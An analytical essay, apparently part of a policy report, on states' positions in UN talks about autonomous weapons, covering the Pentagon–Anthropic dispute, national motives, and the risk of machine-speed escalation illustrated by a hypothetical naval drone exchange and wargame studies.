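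Other evidence suggests that speed now has priority. In January 2026 Hegseth issued a strategy memo to make the department "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". In October the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most of the teams had taken at least first steps towards the department's guidelines for responsible AI. But four of the ten officials surveyed said that their project's requirements did not match those guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once troops were using it. The office that helps to teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small and some projects were at an early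 stage, but the report is one of the few outside checks on how the Pentagon applies its own rules.

Some senators want to turn parts of the policy into law. The June version of the Senate's annual defence bill would have forbidden the military to use AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, a term that the bill, like the policy, did not define. It would also have required the Pentagon to notify Congress of incidents involving autonomous weapons.

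### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon also objects when a supplier tries to set limits. In negotiations over a defence contract worth up to $200 million, Anthropic, which makes Claude, wanted to keep its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes".

Anthropic argued that today's models are not dependable enough to make lethal decisions safely, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. This objection is much narrower than the Holy See's, because it would not apply to a sufficiently dependable model. The Pentagon insisted that once it acquires a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors may not dictate how, according to the law-firm summary in Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation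 Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

Both the Pentagon and its supplier had a point. No army wants to discover during a war that a company has forbidden an operation the army's own lawyers approved. But a manufacturer often knows best where its product fails, and the Pentagon was free to buy from another company.

On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically kept for foreign adversaries. Military contractors had to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic. Days earlier Hegseth had proposed forcing the company to provide its technology under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

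Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., and the two courts reached different results.

- **California:** Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation on 26 March. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes her remark that a Pentagon with real security concerns "could just stop using Claude". On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims and blocked the designation permanently. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond. She also rejected the government's claim that Anthropic might have backdoor access to models in national security systems, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.
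- **Washington:** On 25 September a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case, which concerned a designation under a different rule. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it doing work that the department considered authorised. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the rule turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the decision.

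The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggest. The judges in Washington had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the California case, and said their rule could apply even if Anthropic had no bad motive. After the September decision, the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but other parts of the government could still buy it. Anthropic said it was considering further review. Neither court decided whether fully autonomous weapons are lawful or whether Claude could safely run one.

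The Pentagon has meanwhile secured some of what it wanted by other means. Trump's June memorandum bars companies from disabling models the military has deployed (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). According to the Lieber Institute, OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, reached an agreement that refers to existing policy on human control. OpenAI's terms therefore seem to depend partly on a policy the Pentagon can rewrite.

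If humans stay in the loop for every critical decision, as the Pentagon says, Anthropic's restriction on weapons would have changed little in the Pentagon's current operations. The department may have objected on principle to a company's veto, as it said, or it may have wanted to keep future options open. That second motive is an inference, but the April targeting doctrine makes it plausible.

### Russia

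At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate said its position had not changed. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions" on these weapons, since humanitarian law already applies to them in full. It was willing to endorse the expert group's report and to join further talks.

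Russia wants each state to choose its own form of human control. A government could then count a launch order and a boundary on a map as control, and no other government could show that it had broken a rule. The American standard of "appropriate" judgement is arguably just as open to interpretation, but the United States at least publishes a policy that outsiders can compare with its conduct.

Russia also called it "counterproductive" to discuss the subject anywhere but the CCW. Britain, India, South Korea and South Africa also prefer the CCW, so this position alone proves little. But the CCW does suit a state that wants no new rules, because the state can block them there.

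The war in Ukraine seems to be one reason Russia resists binding limits, though its diplomats don't mention it. Russia's army is fighting under heavy jamming and, if the Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia strike is right, may already be using drones that pick their own targets. An Associated Press report published by WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, describes Russia and the United States as wanting fewer restrictions on developing such weapons. This is the reporters' interpretation, and neither government puts it that way.

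### Israel, India and Turkey

In December 2021 Human Rights Watch said Russia, the United States, India and Israel were primarily responsible for preventing negotiations on a treaty on autonomous weapons. Reuters reported in 2026 that Israel still opposed negotiations, saying existing law is sufficient. At earlier CCW meetings, Israeli delegates also argued that autonomous weapons might comply with the law better than soldiers do.

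Israel has a commercial and military interest in autonomous weapons. Its industry has built the Harpy since the early 1990s and sold it to China, India and Turkey, among others. But the ICRC's proposal would allow a weapon that attacks only military radars, so wanting to keep the Harpy cannot fully explain Israel's position. Israel may want weapons that attack a wider range of targets, or it may distrust any new rule that hostile governments could cite against it, but its public statements don't make clear which.

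India speaks more openly about security. In September its ambassador told the United Nations meeting that states "inhabit different security realities", that rules should not impede legitimate research, and that nobody should stigmatise emerging technologies. India wanted the expert group to have more time to deliberate, and states to compare how they apply the principles already agreed. It has disputed borders with China and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, and in May 2025 it used Israeli-made loitering munitions in a brief conflict with Pakistan.

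Pakistan is in the same dangerous region but draws the opposite conclusion. Human Rights Watch listed it among the states that wanted new law. A threatened state's support for a ban may depend on whether it expects to be ahead of its rival. India has a much larger economy and arms budget, so Pakistan has more to gain from a rule that restrains both.

Turkey supports the American preference for guidelines, according to the diplomats quoted in Military Times. It too has an arms industry to protect. In 2021 United Nations investigators reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM, against convoys and retreating fighters. They wrote that it could attack without a data link to its operator, which led some analysts to call it fully autonomous. STM disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's strikes. The investigators'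 report did not establish that software had chosen anyone who died.

### China

China has said for years that it supports a ban, which makes it look quite different from the other five. In 2018 it told the CCW that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. In 2021 Human Rights Watch counted it among the 40 states calling for new law, but with the note "on use only", meaning China would still let states develop and produce the weapons.

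The definition matters more than the promise. In papers for the CCW, China has described the weapons it considers unacceptable by five features:

- They carry enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the mission.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and extend their own abilities beyond what people expected.

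If the ban covers only weapons with all five features, it would prohibit almost nothing an army would want. A munition that hunts people across a province falls outside the ban if its operator can switch it off. So does a Harpy, because it attacks only radars and does not learn. The ban would therefore restrict China very little, and it lets Chinese diplomats side with the majority on the principle.

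A narrow ban on use could be a first step. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons but not their production, and it still helped to make them disreputable. But China has not pressed for a narrow ban lately. In 2026 it abstained on the UN resolution that called for negotiations. In its short statement at the September meeting, it welcomed the expert group's report and supported the "continuous development of rules", but did not mention a prohibition.

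China's military plans may explain why it would want a narrow definition. Its 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon, and its companies have developed armed drones and drone swarms. In November 2019, Mark Esper, then US defense secretary, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. Esper was speaking for a rival, and the drones may not be able to do what the manufacturers claim. Still, a government that meant to stay out of this field would have reason to stop such exports.

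### Whether existing law is enough

The ICRC argues that humanitarian law does not deal adequately with the particular risks of autonomous weapons. A commander must take feasible precautions, for instance, but no treaty specifies how long a munition may search for targets she has not seen. One army might allow ten minutes and another a week, and both could claim in good faith to have met the same duty. Austria warned in September of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

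The American delegation partly concedes that the law is not clear enough. At the same meeting, it asked for more time to explain how existing rules apply to these weapons, and the group would not need years to clarify the rules if they were already clear enough. The United States can answer that this doesn't require a treaty, and its real disagreement with its critics is over whether it does.

States have faced this choice before, with mines. Anyone who laid a mine already had a duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but in 1996 the CCW's parties agreed on detailed rules as well. Under their amended protocol, at least nine in ten anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. The United States, Russia, Israel, India, Turkey and China have all joined that protocol, so they evidently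 saw a use then for specific, binding limits in addition to general duties.

The major powers could reply that mines were an old technology whose effects everyone knew, while limits that states set on software in 2028 might look foolish by 2035. It is reasonable to worry about fixing technical details too early. That worry counts less against limits on how long a weapon may search, how large an area it may cover and what it may attack, because those limits govern how people use the weapon, whatever software it runs. States can also amend a treaty's technical annex as they learn more.

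Non-binding guidelines are easier to revise than binding limits, but this also makes them less reassuring to governments that fear their rivals. Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite Directive 3000.09, and he needed no other country's consent. Chinese planners cannot rely on the directive staying the same next year, and American planners can rely even less on Russia's assurance that each state will choose its own form of control.

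## Why most other states want binding limits

A government that fears its rivals' weapons can also respond by asking for a treaty. By May 2025, more than 120 countries supported negotiating one on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). In Geneva their diplomats talk mostly about humanity and the law of war, but most of these countries also have something to gain. That doesn't make them insincere or their arguments weaker, but their motives affect what kind of limit they will accept and whether they would keep supporting it if it became burdensome.

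### Pakistan and its stronger neighbour

In 2016 Pakistan told a United Nations debate that autonomous weapons would be "illegal, unethical, inhumane and unaccountable as well as destabilizing". Its *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023) gives more space to the strategic argument. Pakistan expected that a state which risked none of its own soldiers would go to war more readily and find pre-emptive strikes more tempting. Such a state might also secretly kill chosen people in another country. Pakistan has experienced similar attacks, which American drones flown remotely by human pilots carried out in its border region between 2004 and 2018.

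Pakistan proposed rules that would suit a country in its position. Every permitted weapon would have to attack only objectives that are military by nature, operate only where there are no civilians, and let a person interrupt it at any stage. The last condition would outlaw the Harpys that Israel has sold to India, because nobody can call off a Harpy after launch.

Pakistan's record on other weapons suggests that national interest strongly influences its position. From 2009 it used the consensus rule at the Conference on Disarmament, another negotiating body in Geneva, to block talks on a treaty against producing material for nuclear bombs, because it feared the treaty would leave India with the larger stock. On autonomous weapons, Pakistan wants negotiations that other states oppose. APP's *Pakistan pushes for talks for regulating autonomous weapons systems* quotes its appeal to a "handful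 of states" to stop opposing them. Both positions make sense for the weaker of two rivals, while a general belief in disarmament would explain only the second.

Fear of a rival also explains why Pakistan cares so much about making limits legally binding. It wrote in 2023 that other governments cannot verify national measures, and that voluntary steps can complement binding rules but cannot replace them. It warned that if states failed to agree on law, they would have to defend themselves with whatever capabilities they had. Pakistan already builds armed drones, so this sounds like notice that it will join an arms race unless states agree on binding limits.

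### States that expect to be targets

The State of Palestine, a party to the CCW, told the preparatory meeting in September 2026 that armies develop and test these technologies mostly on people in the Global South, including Palestinians. It said sellers then market them as "battle-tested", according to the automatic United Nations transcript. It asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that nobody can meaningfully control and on all systems designed or used to target people. Palestine has no air force and no prospect of matching Israel's drones, so it would give up very little under such a ban.

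A woman who objects to a munition circling over her street is protecting her children, and she also believes that nobody should treat people that way, so there is little point in asking whether the motive in such a case is moral or selfish. Her interest is a reason for outsiders to check her facts, but not to discount the principle.

A treaty on autonomous weapons might do less for Palestinians than their delegates hope. It would probably not cover the best-documented targeting software in Gaza, which is decision support. Palestine's wider demand, that all weapons stay under meaningful human control, could cover this software, but only if states agreed that a twenty-second human check doesn't count as meaningful control.

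### Armed groups, criminals and police

Caribbean governments have more reason to worry about gangs, which already fight the police with smuggled guns, than about foreign armies, which few of them expect to attack. In September 2023 the Caribbean Community, a group of 15 mostly small states and territories, declared its support for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons at a conference in Port of Spain. West African governments made a similar declaration in Freetown in April 2024.

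The following year, Barbados, Trinidad and Tobago and Sierra Leone were among the sponsors of a UN resolution that warned of proliferation "to unauthorized recipients and non-State actors", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Anews reports that before the November 2026 conference, the UN human rights office also warned that unless states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminal organisations could get hold of them more and more easily.

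Armed groups in countries including Nigeria and Mexico already drop explosives from ordinary drones. Soldiers or police can jam these drones and sometimes trace the pilot, but neither method works against a drone that recognises its own target. An armed group with such drones would also need fewer skilled pilots, and it could copy the software for free once someone had written it.

Gangs do not sign treaties, so a treaty could restrain them only indirectly. If fewer factories made the weapons and fewer armies stored them, thieves and corrupt officers would have fewer to take. The Mine Ban Treaty has worked partly in this way. Armed groups still build improvised mines, but the legal trade in factory-made anti-personnel mines has almost ended. Software is harder to control than a mine factory. A group with some technical skill could assemble a crude weapon from a commercial drone, a small computer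 and free image-recognition code. A treaty would therefore be more likely to keep the best autonomous weapons from such groups than to keep all autonomous weapons from them.

Human rights groups also fear what repressive governments would do with cheap autonomous weapons. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) gives the example of a swarm programmed to kill everyone in a red sweater or everyone carrying a poster. A new CCW protocol might not prevent this, because the CCW applies to armed conflict and police could use the swarm against a demonstration in peacetime. A ban on developing and selling such weapons would help more than a ban on using them in war. A government that asked for limits on its own police would gain no military advantage, so such a request would be good evidence of a moral motive.

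### Influence for states with little power

Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, so a treaty would not restrict any soldiers of its own. In February 2023 it hosted a conference of Latin American and Caribbean states in Belén, which ended with a call for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Six years earlier, a Costa Rican ambassador had presided over the talks that produced the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons. This work gives a country of about five million people more influence than it would otherwise have. It is also a kind of defence policy, because a state without an army depends on other states obeying the law.

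Other governments have gained similar standing. Mexico led the talks that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1967, and the diplomat who ran them later shared the Nobel Peace Prize. Austria introduced the UN's resolutions on autonomous weapons, and at a meeting in September 2026 it called drawing a line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons "a legal, ethical, and moral imperative". The Philippines told the same meeting that the great military powers should not dominate the discussion. *Killer algorithms need rules*, an opinion article in the Pakistani newspaper The News, argues that the voluntary norms those powers prefer would leave other countries "outside both innovation and rule-making".

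Most supporters of binding limits have kept to the CCW, where a single objection can deny them any result, rather than sign a treaty among friendly states that leaves out the major powers. According to the United Nations transcript, Brazil said in September that the CCW offered the best path to meaningful rules but that states could not postpone them indefinitely, and South Africa warned against moving the talks elsewhere. The supporters' persistence suggests that they want to restrain the armies most likely to use the weapons, which a treaty among friendly states would not do, even if it earned its signatories credit.

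Mexico and Brazil also objected to cuts the expert group had made to its text. Both wanted firmer language on whether a weapon's behaviour is predictable and whether investigators can trace how it came to attack. Mexico asked for stronger provisions on testing and preventing bias as well. A government that only wanted to look good would have had less reason to make such detailed requests about how weapons work.

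### Armies that want to know the rules

Norway expects to fight alongside its NATO allies, and it has an arms industry. The Norwegian company Kongsberg makes the Naval Strike Missile, whose software can recognise a ship by its infrared image. If each ally applies its own standard of human control, a Norwegian officer who asks for support may not know whether the munitions that arrive will search for their own targets, or for how long. An engineer designing a weapon for the 2030s also needs some idea of what the law will allow by then.

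Norway told the September meeting that states still had to determine "where the limits of acceptable autonomy lie". It regretted that the expert group's report did not require a person to authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or targets. New Zealand argued that a binding instrument would set common obligations and standards, and Austria also asked for legal clarity. These statements came from diplomats, and the three countries' armed forces may be less enthusiastic.

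Norway and Switzerland want a binding instrument but would accept guidelines or political commitments alongside it. This makes sense if clarity is important to them, because an officer can learn a good deal from detailed guidelines. Guidelines would do much less for Pakistan, which mainly worries that a rival would ignore them.

### Britain, France, Germany and Singapore

Britain, France and Germany proposed negotiating an instrument without deciding beforehand whether it would be binding, a Human Rights Watch official told Reuters in a report carried by The Straits Times. But WGCU lists France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. The Reuters account is more specific and fits what the two governments said in September, when neither asked for a binding instrument. France was open to a mandate to negotiate a future instrument but would work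 towards any mandate that everyone could accept, and Germany wanted a "meaningful instrument".

All three countries are rearming because of Russia and rely on the United States as an ally. Leaving the legal form open keeps the Americans in the talks and lets the three governments see the rules before they commit their forces. They have not given these reasons publicly, but moral conviction alone does not easily explain their proposal. The conference ended close to their position, since the expert group is to recommend whether its instrument should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

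France also sets its own limit, rejecting autonomous lethal systems but permitting partially autonomous ones, according to UA.News' *Geneva to discuss restrictions on autonomous lethal weapons*, which cites The Japan Times. French officials have described the weapons they reject as operating entirely outside the chain of command. No general wants such a weapon, so France gives up little by refusing it. How restrictive its position is depends largely on how long a partially autonomous weapon may search for targets and what it may attack.

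Singapore is small, rich and well armed, and it is undecided. It told the September meeting that many would consider a binding instrument "the gold standard", but that a premature one would not meet that standard. It said the treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building and using these weapons stayed outside it. Costa Rica and Singapore have similar populations, so being small does not by itself lead a state to support a treaty. Unlike Costa Rica, which has no army, Singapore has a modern one that might want the weapons.

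### Ukraine

Few countries need weapons that work under jamming as much as Ukraine does. Yet the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing The Guardian, lists Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or would have accepted one, without specifying which position Ukraine took.

Ukraine would gain from a rule that bound Russia, particularly if Russian drones are already choosing their own targets. It also wants to join the European Union, and many EU members favour negotiations. But Ukraine's diplomats had good reason to expect Russia to block a binding mandate, so they could agree to one with little risk that it would ever restrict Ukrainian drones.

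Ukraine's conduct at home is better evidence, though also mixed. The rule Kokhanovskyi describes, which leaves the final decision to a person, is a real sacrifice for an army short of pilots and suggests that Ukraine would accept limits, but its trials in Crimea suggest otherwise. Ukraine may be willing to give up such weapons if Russia does too, while making sure it has them if Russia refuses.

### The joint statement of November 2025

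States with very different interests have signed the same text. In November 2025 Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a joint statement on behalf of 42 parties to the CCW and two observers, Kiribati and Thailand. The signatories called the expert group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument and said states could settle their remaining differences during the talks. By September 2026 Brazil was speaking for 47 states, and Algeria made a similar appeal on behalf of the treaty's African parties.

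France, Germany, Italy and Sweden, which all export arms, signed the 2025 statement, and so did Palestine, Sierra Leone and Mozambique. Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025) notes that the signatories include states with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons and states that the weapons could harm most. The campaign considers this encouraging, because a treaty would have more effect if both kinds of state joined it.

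The signatories could agree partly because they left out the hardest questions. They asked for "an instrument" without saying it must be binding, and they did not call for a ban on weapons that target people. So Pakistan could sign hoping for a protocol, and Germany could sign hoping for something the United States might accept. Their signatures show that they wanted to negotiate, but much less about which terms they would accept.

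Britain, Ukraine, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did not sign the joint statement. In 2025 the last four gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, because they feared Russia and wanted the option of laying mines. Finland also gave notice but still signed the statement. Norway, which also borders Russia, signed it too. Fear of invasion seems to make governments warier of limits, although some still accept negotiations.

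### What support costs

Sceptics reply that it is easy to favour a ban on weapons one doesn't have. Cuba is a good example. In September 2026 it demanded a binding ban on autonomous weapons, and in the same speech it refused to move from the CCW's original protocol on mines to the stricter one of 1996. Cuba regards mines as part of what it called the legitimate defence of its territory, and it called any attempt to change its mind an error. It therefore wants to keep a weapon it relies on and ban one that its enemies are more likely to have.

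Sceptics who say that only states with nothing to lose support limits have more trouble explaining who has joined since. France, Germany, Italy and Norway were not among the 40 states that Human Rights Watch listed in December 2021 as wanting new law. All four signed the joint statement four years later, when they had more reason to want the weapons. But the request had also become milder, from new law to an instrument of unspecified form, which may explain some of the new support.

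What a state would give up depends on what the limit covers. The Naval Strike Missile attacks warships, which are military by nature, so Norway could probably keep it under a rule that restricted only the types of target. Germany might have to give up more. Helsing, a company in Munich, makes a strike drone called the HX-2 and advertises that the drone can find its target again after losing the signal, with a person making the critical decisions. A treaty might let the German army keep the HX-2 in that form but forbid a later version that searched for vehicles by itself. If jamming got worse, the army might want that version, and nobody knows whether Germany would still support the limit then.

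A consensus rule also makes support less risky, because any government at the November conference could back a strong mandate knowing that Russia or the United States was likely to block it. Speeches and signatures in Geneva are therefore weaker evidence of a state's motives than what it forbids its own forces to do, or whether it would join a treaty that its rivals had rejected.

Saying that these states have "nothing to give up" is less accurate for autonomous drones than for stealth bombers, which most governments could never afford. A hundred drones at $20,000 each would cost less than one modern tank. Nigeria and Mozambique, which both joined the statement in November 2025, are fighting insurgents in regions too large for their armies to watch. Cheap munitions that search for targets by themselves would tempt any government in that position, so a treaty could deny these two states a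 weapon they might otherwise buy within a few years.

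## Whether autonomous weapons make war likelier or harder to stop

Critics of autonomous weapons claim that leaders use force more readily when none of their own people can die, a view Pope Leo shares in his encyclical. They also claim that two armies of machines could escalate a clash into a war before anyone had time to stop them. If both claims are right, autonomous weapons would damage strategic stability, a condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first or to escalate a crisis. Evidence for one claim does little to support the other, though, because the first concerns leaders' decisions and the second concerns fighting that spreads too quickly for leaders to decide anything.

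### When none of one's own soldiers can die

Suppose a prime minister wants to destroy a militia's camp twenty kilometres across the border. Her generals propose a helicopter raid by forty commandos and expect two of them to die. If a helicopter crashes, the militia may also capture the survivors and show them on television. The generals then offer to send thirty autonomous munitions instead. The threat from the camp and the neighbouring government's likely anger are unchanged, but the prime minister would no longer have to answer to families or parliament for dead or captured soldiers. If that was what held her back, she will now attack.

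By reducing casualties among a country's own troops, autonomous weapons would make war likelier only where fear of those casualties was the main deterrent. That is often true of raids on weak opponents. Between nuclear powers, the fear of retaliation matters far more, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed that some governments will accept enormous losses anyway. It is therefore more plausible that autonomous weapons would lead to many small attacks than to more great wars.

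In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer make a stronger version of the claim. They argue that three factors together give a government a strong incentive to attack first: uncrewed weapons reduce the political risk of fighting, especially in democracies; they can be cheap; and swarms of them are hard to defend against. They concede that none of these factors would change much alone, and that armies don't necessarily use a weapon more because it is cheap.

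Most of the evidence comes from drones with human pilots. The United States carried out more than 400 drone strikes in Pakistan, a country with which it was not at war, without putting an American pilot in danger. Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur who objected to killing by machine, wrote that drones "make it easier for States to deploy deadly and targeted force" on other states' territory (quoted in Altmann and Sauer). President Barack Obama, who ordered most of the strikes, admitted in a 2013 speech that drones could escape the public scrutiny that sending troops invites, and could tempt a president to treat them as a cure-all for terrorism.

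Low risk to a country's own forces has also weakened a legal check on war. American law requires a president to end hostilities within about 60 days unless Congress approves them. In June 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that this limit did not apply to its air campaign in Libya, partly because no American ground troops were there and casualties were unlikely. The campaign used piloted jets as well as drones, so it illustrates the effect of low risk more than the effect of any particular weapon.

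Research on public opinion partly supports the claim that autonomous weapons make war likelier by reducing casualties. In *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973), the political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties grew tenfold. On that pattern, support falls as much when casualties rise from 100 to 1,000 as when they rise from 1,000 to 10,000, so a weapon that prevents the early losses prevents much of the fall in support. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argued in *Paying the Human Costs of War* (2009) that Americans will tolerate casualties if they expect to win. James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke ran survey experiments on drones for *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018) and concluded that drones had important but nuanced effects on Americans'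 support for using force. Leaders may care less about their own side's casualties than critics assume, though nobody in these studies was deciding whether to go to war.

Autonomy adds less to this mechanism than removing the pilot from the aircraft did. It would give drone crews near the front the safety that a pilot in Nevada already has, but the prime minister would have needed only a remotely piloted drone to strike the militia camp.

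Defenders reply that low-risk force can replace something worse. In the same speech, Obama argued that invading the places where terrorists hid would have killed more people than drone strikes did. That may be true in some cases, but nobody can observe the war that a strike replaced, and in other cases the alternative was to do nothing. *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* describes an older version of this problem. The British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart argued in 1954 that if the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely, it also made limited war more possible. Drones could similarly prevent an invasion but encourage many raids.

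Cheap weapons also help defenders. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, wants to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invades, according to the Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026), a report on a wargame about undersea drones. He hopes this would give other forces a month to arrive. If Chinese planners believed it would work, they would have less reason to invade. A promise to defend an ally is also easier to believe if keeping it will not lead to thousands of deaths. But the Atlantic Council adds that it is harder to tell who sent an undersea drone than who sent a crewed submarine. That helps a defender very little, but it could help a government that wants to sink a ship and deny it.

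Altmann and Sauer expect swarms to favour attackers because they can arrive from many directions at once. The war in Ukraine is some evidence against this on land, since drones inflict heavy losses when either army gathers vehicles for an attack. But it is weak evidence about surprise attacks on airfields or headquarters, which Operation Spiderweb suggests drones are good at.

### Forty-five seconds in a strait

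The danger of machine speed is easiest to see in a hypothetical exchange. A northern and a southern navy face each other in a strait during a crisis. Each has fifty armed drones in the air, three kilometres from the other's. Both navies have programmed their drones to dodge an apparent attack, fire at its source, and attack the enemy's launch ship after losing ten drones. Each launch ship has a crew of sixty and is ten kilometres from the enemy's drones. The drones' missiles fly at 300 metres a second.

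| Time | What happens | What the software is reacting to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Sunlight flashes off a southern drone, and a northern drone classifies it as a missile launch | One camera's mistake |
| 0.3 s | The northern drones share the alarm and scatter, some of them towards the southern group | The same mistake, passed to fifty machines |
| 1 s | The southern software classifies the sudden approach as an attack, and its drones fire | A real movement, misunderstood |
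| 1.5 s | The northern drones detect the launches and fire back | Real missiles |
| 12 s | Missiles have hit, and each side has lost more than ten drones; the survivors fire at the enemy's ship | Real losses |
| 45 s | Missiles reach both ships and kill sailors | A rule written months earlier |

The false reading of sunlight comes from Altmann and Sauer, who also mention sudden moves by the other side and simple malfunctions. It is the only factual error in the exchange, because from the first second onwards each side's software reacts to something the other side really did. Afterwards, both navies could publish their logs unaltered, and in each the enemy would seem to have started the exchange.

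A duty officer would have twelve seconds to see an alarm, work out that it was false and stop the drones before they fired at a ship. The officer could halt only their own side's drones, and the other navy's would still be attacking. An officer who ordered a halt might lose every drone and the ship as well.

Such false alarms can be dangerous even if they are rare. If each of the 100 drones examines ten images a second, together they examine 3.6 million an hour. A classifier that mistook only one image in a billion for a launch would still raise a false alarm about once every twelve days. Requiring a second sensor to agree would help a great deal, but only if the same flash of light could not fool both.

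Engineers cannot fully test the exchange beforehand either, because neither navy has the other's software. Two sets of rules that are each sensible can produce an absurd result together. Altmann and Sauer describe how two sellers' pricing programs drove an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon in April 2011. One program set its price just below its rival's, and the other about 27% above. Each round multiplied both prices by about 1.27, so a book that started at $100 would pass $20 million in just over fifty rounds. Nobody had bought the book by the time a seller noticed the price.

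Another example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped cause a sudden collapse in American share prices. Automatic circuit breakers suspended trading and gave people time to think. A stock exchange can do this because it has authority over everyone who trades on it. No authority can stop both sides from fighting in a naval battle, although two governments could agree in advance on rules that made their machines pause.

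In the strait scenario, much also depends on what the weapons are permitted to do. If the southern drones may dodge but may not fire until something hits them, the exchange ends after one second. If a person has to approve any attack on a ship with people on board, it ends after twelve seconds with some broken drones. A ship's automatic defence gun reacts just as quickly, but it fires only at what is about to hit the ship, not at whoever sent it. Navies have relied on such guns for more than forty years without starting a war this way. Autonomy therefore makes escalation at machine speed possible, but only if both sides permit their weapons to fire on warning and to widen the fight. Altmann and Sauer accept that the mechanism would not operate against an enemy without autonomous weapons.

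Their best reply is that armies will grant those permissions. Drones that wait to be hit before firing may lose to drones that do not, and a commander who believes this will choose the faster setting. Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the revision of Directive 3000.09, examined the same pressure in *When Speed Kills* (2019). GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of his talk, reports that he traced the effects on deterrence and escalation to the weapons' speed and the loss of human control over choices in battle. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his point that an army fighting at machine speed can lose sooner as well as win sooner. That could cause a war without any malfunction, because a government that expects to lose its defences within an hour of the first shot has a reason to fire first.

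### What players did in wargames

No two states have fought a battle like the one in the strait, so researchers have had to ask people to imagine one. RAND, an American research institute that often works for the armed forces, ran the best-known wargame on the subject. *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), RAND's interview with lead researcher Yuna Wong, describes an imagined future in which China dominated its part of Asia, the Americans, Japanese and South Koreans tried to counter its power, and all sides had autonomous systems. The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone much caring, but the fighting escalated until people died, and Wong says the game was different after that.

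*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND's report on the game, found that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation and that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. To show resolve, players changed how much autonomy they gave their machines, much as a government might put its troops on alert. In a real crisis, the enemy could easily miss this signal, or learn of it only when the weapon fires. Troops leaving their barracks are visible from a satellite, but a weapon looks the same from outside whatever its software setting. The report adds that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

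RAND called the report exploratory, which is fair for a study of one game. In any such game, someone must also decide how machines that do not exist would behave, so a designer who expects them to overreact can build that result into the rules. Timothy Heath, also a RAND researcher, warns more broadly in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan* (2023) against using games built to study combat to answer political questions, such as how to control escalation, because the two kinds of question need different information.

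CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more rigorous study from early 2023, which ran crisis games as a randomised trial. Players faced a rival whose level of AI was uncertain. Different levels of AI had no observable effect on strategy, and players still tended to combine diplomatic, economic and military tools. This is reassuring about how people plan in a crisis when they know the other side has AI. It doesn't contradict RAND's result, because the games didn't test what happens when opposing weapons react to each other.

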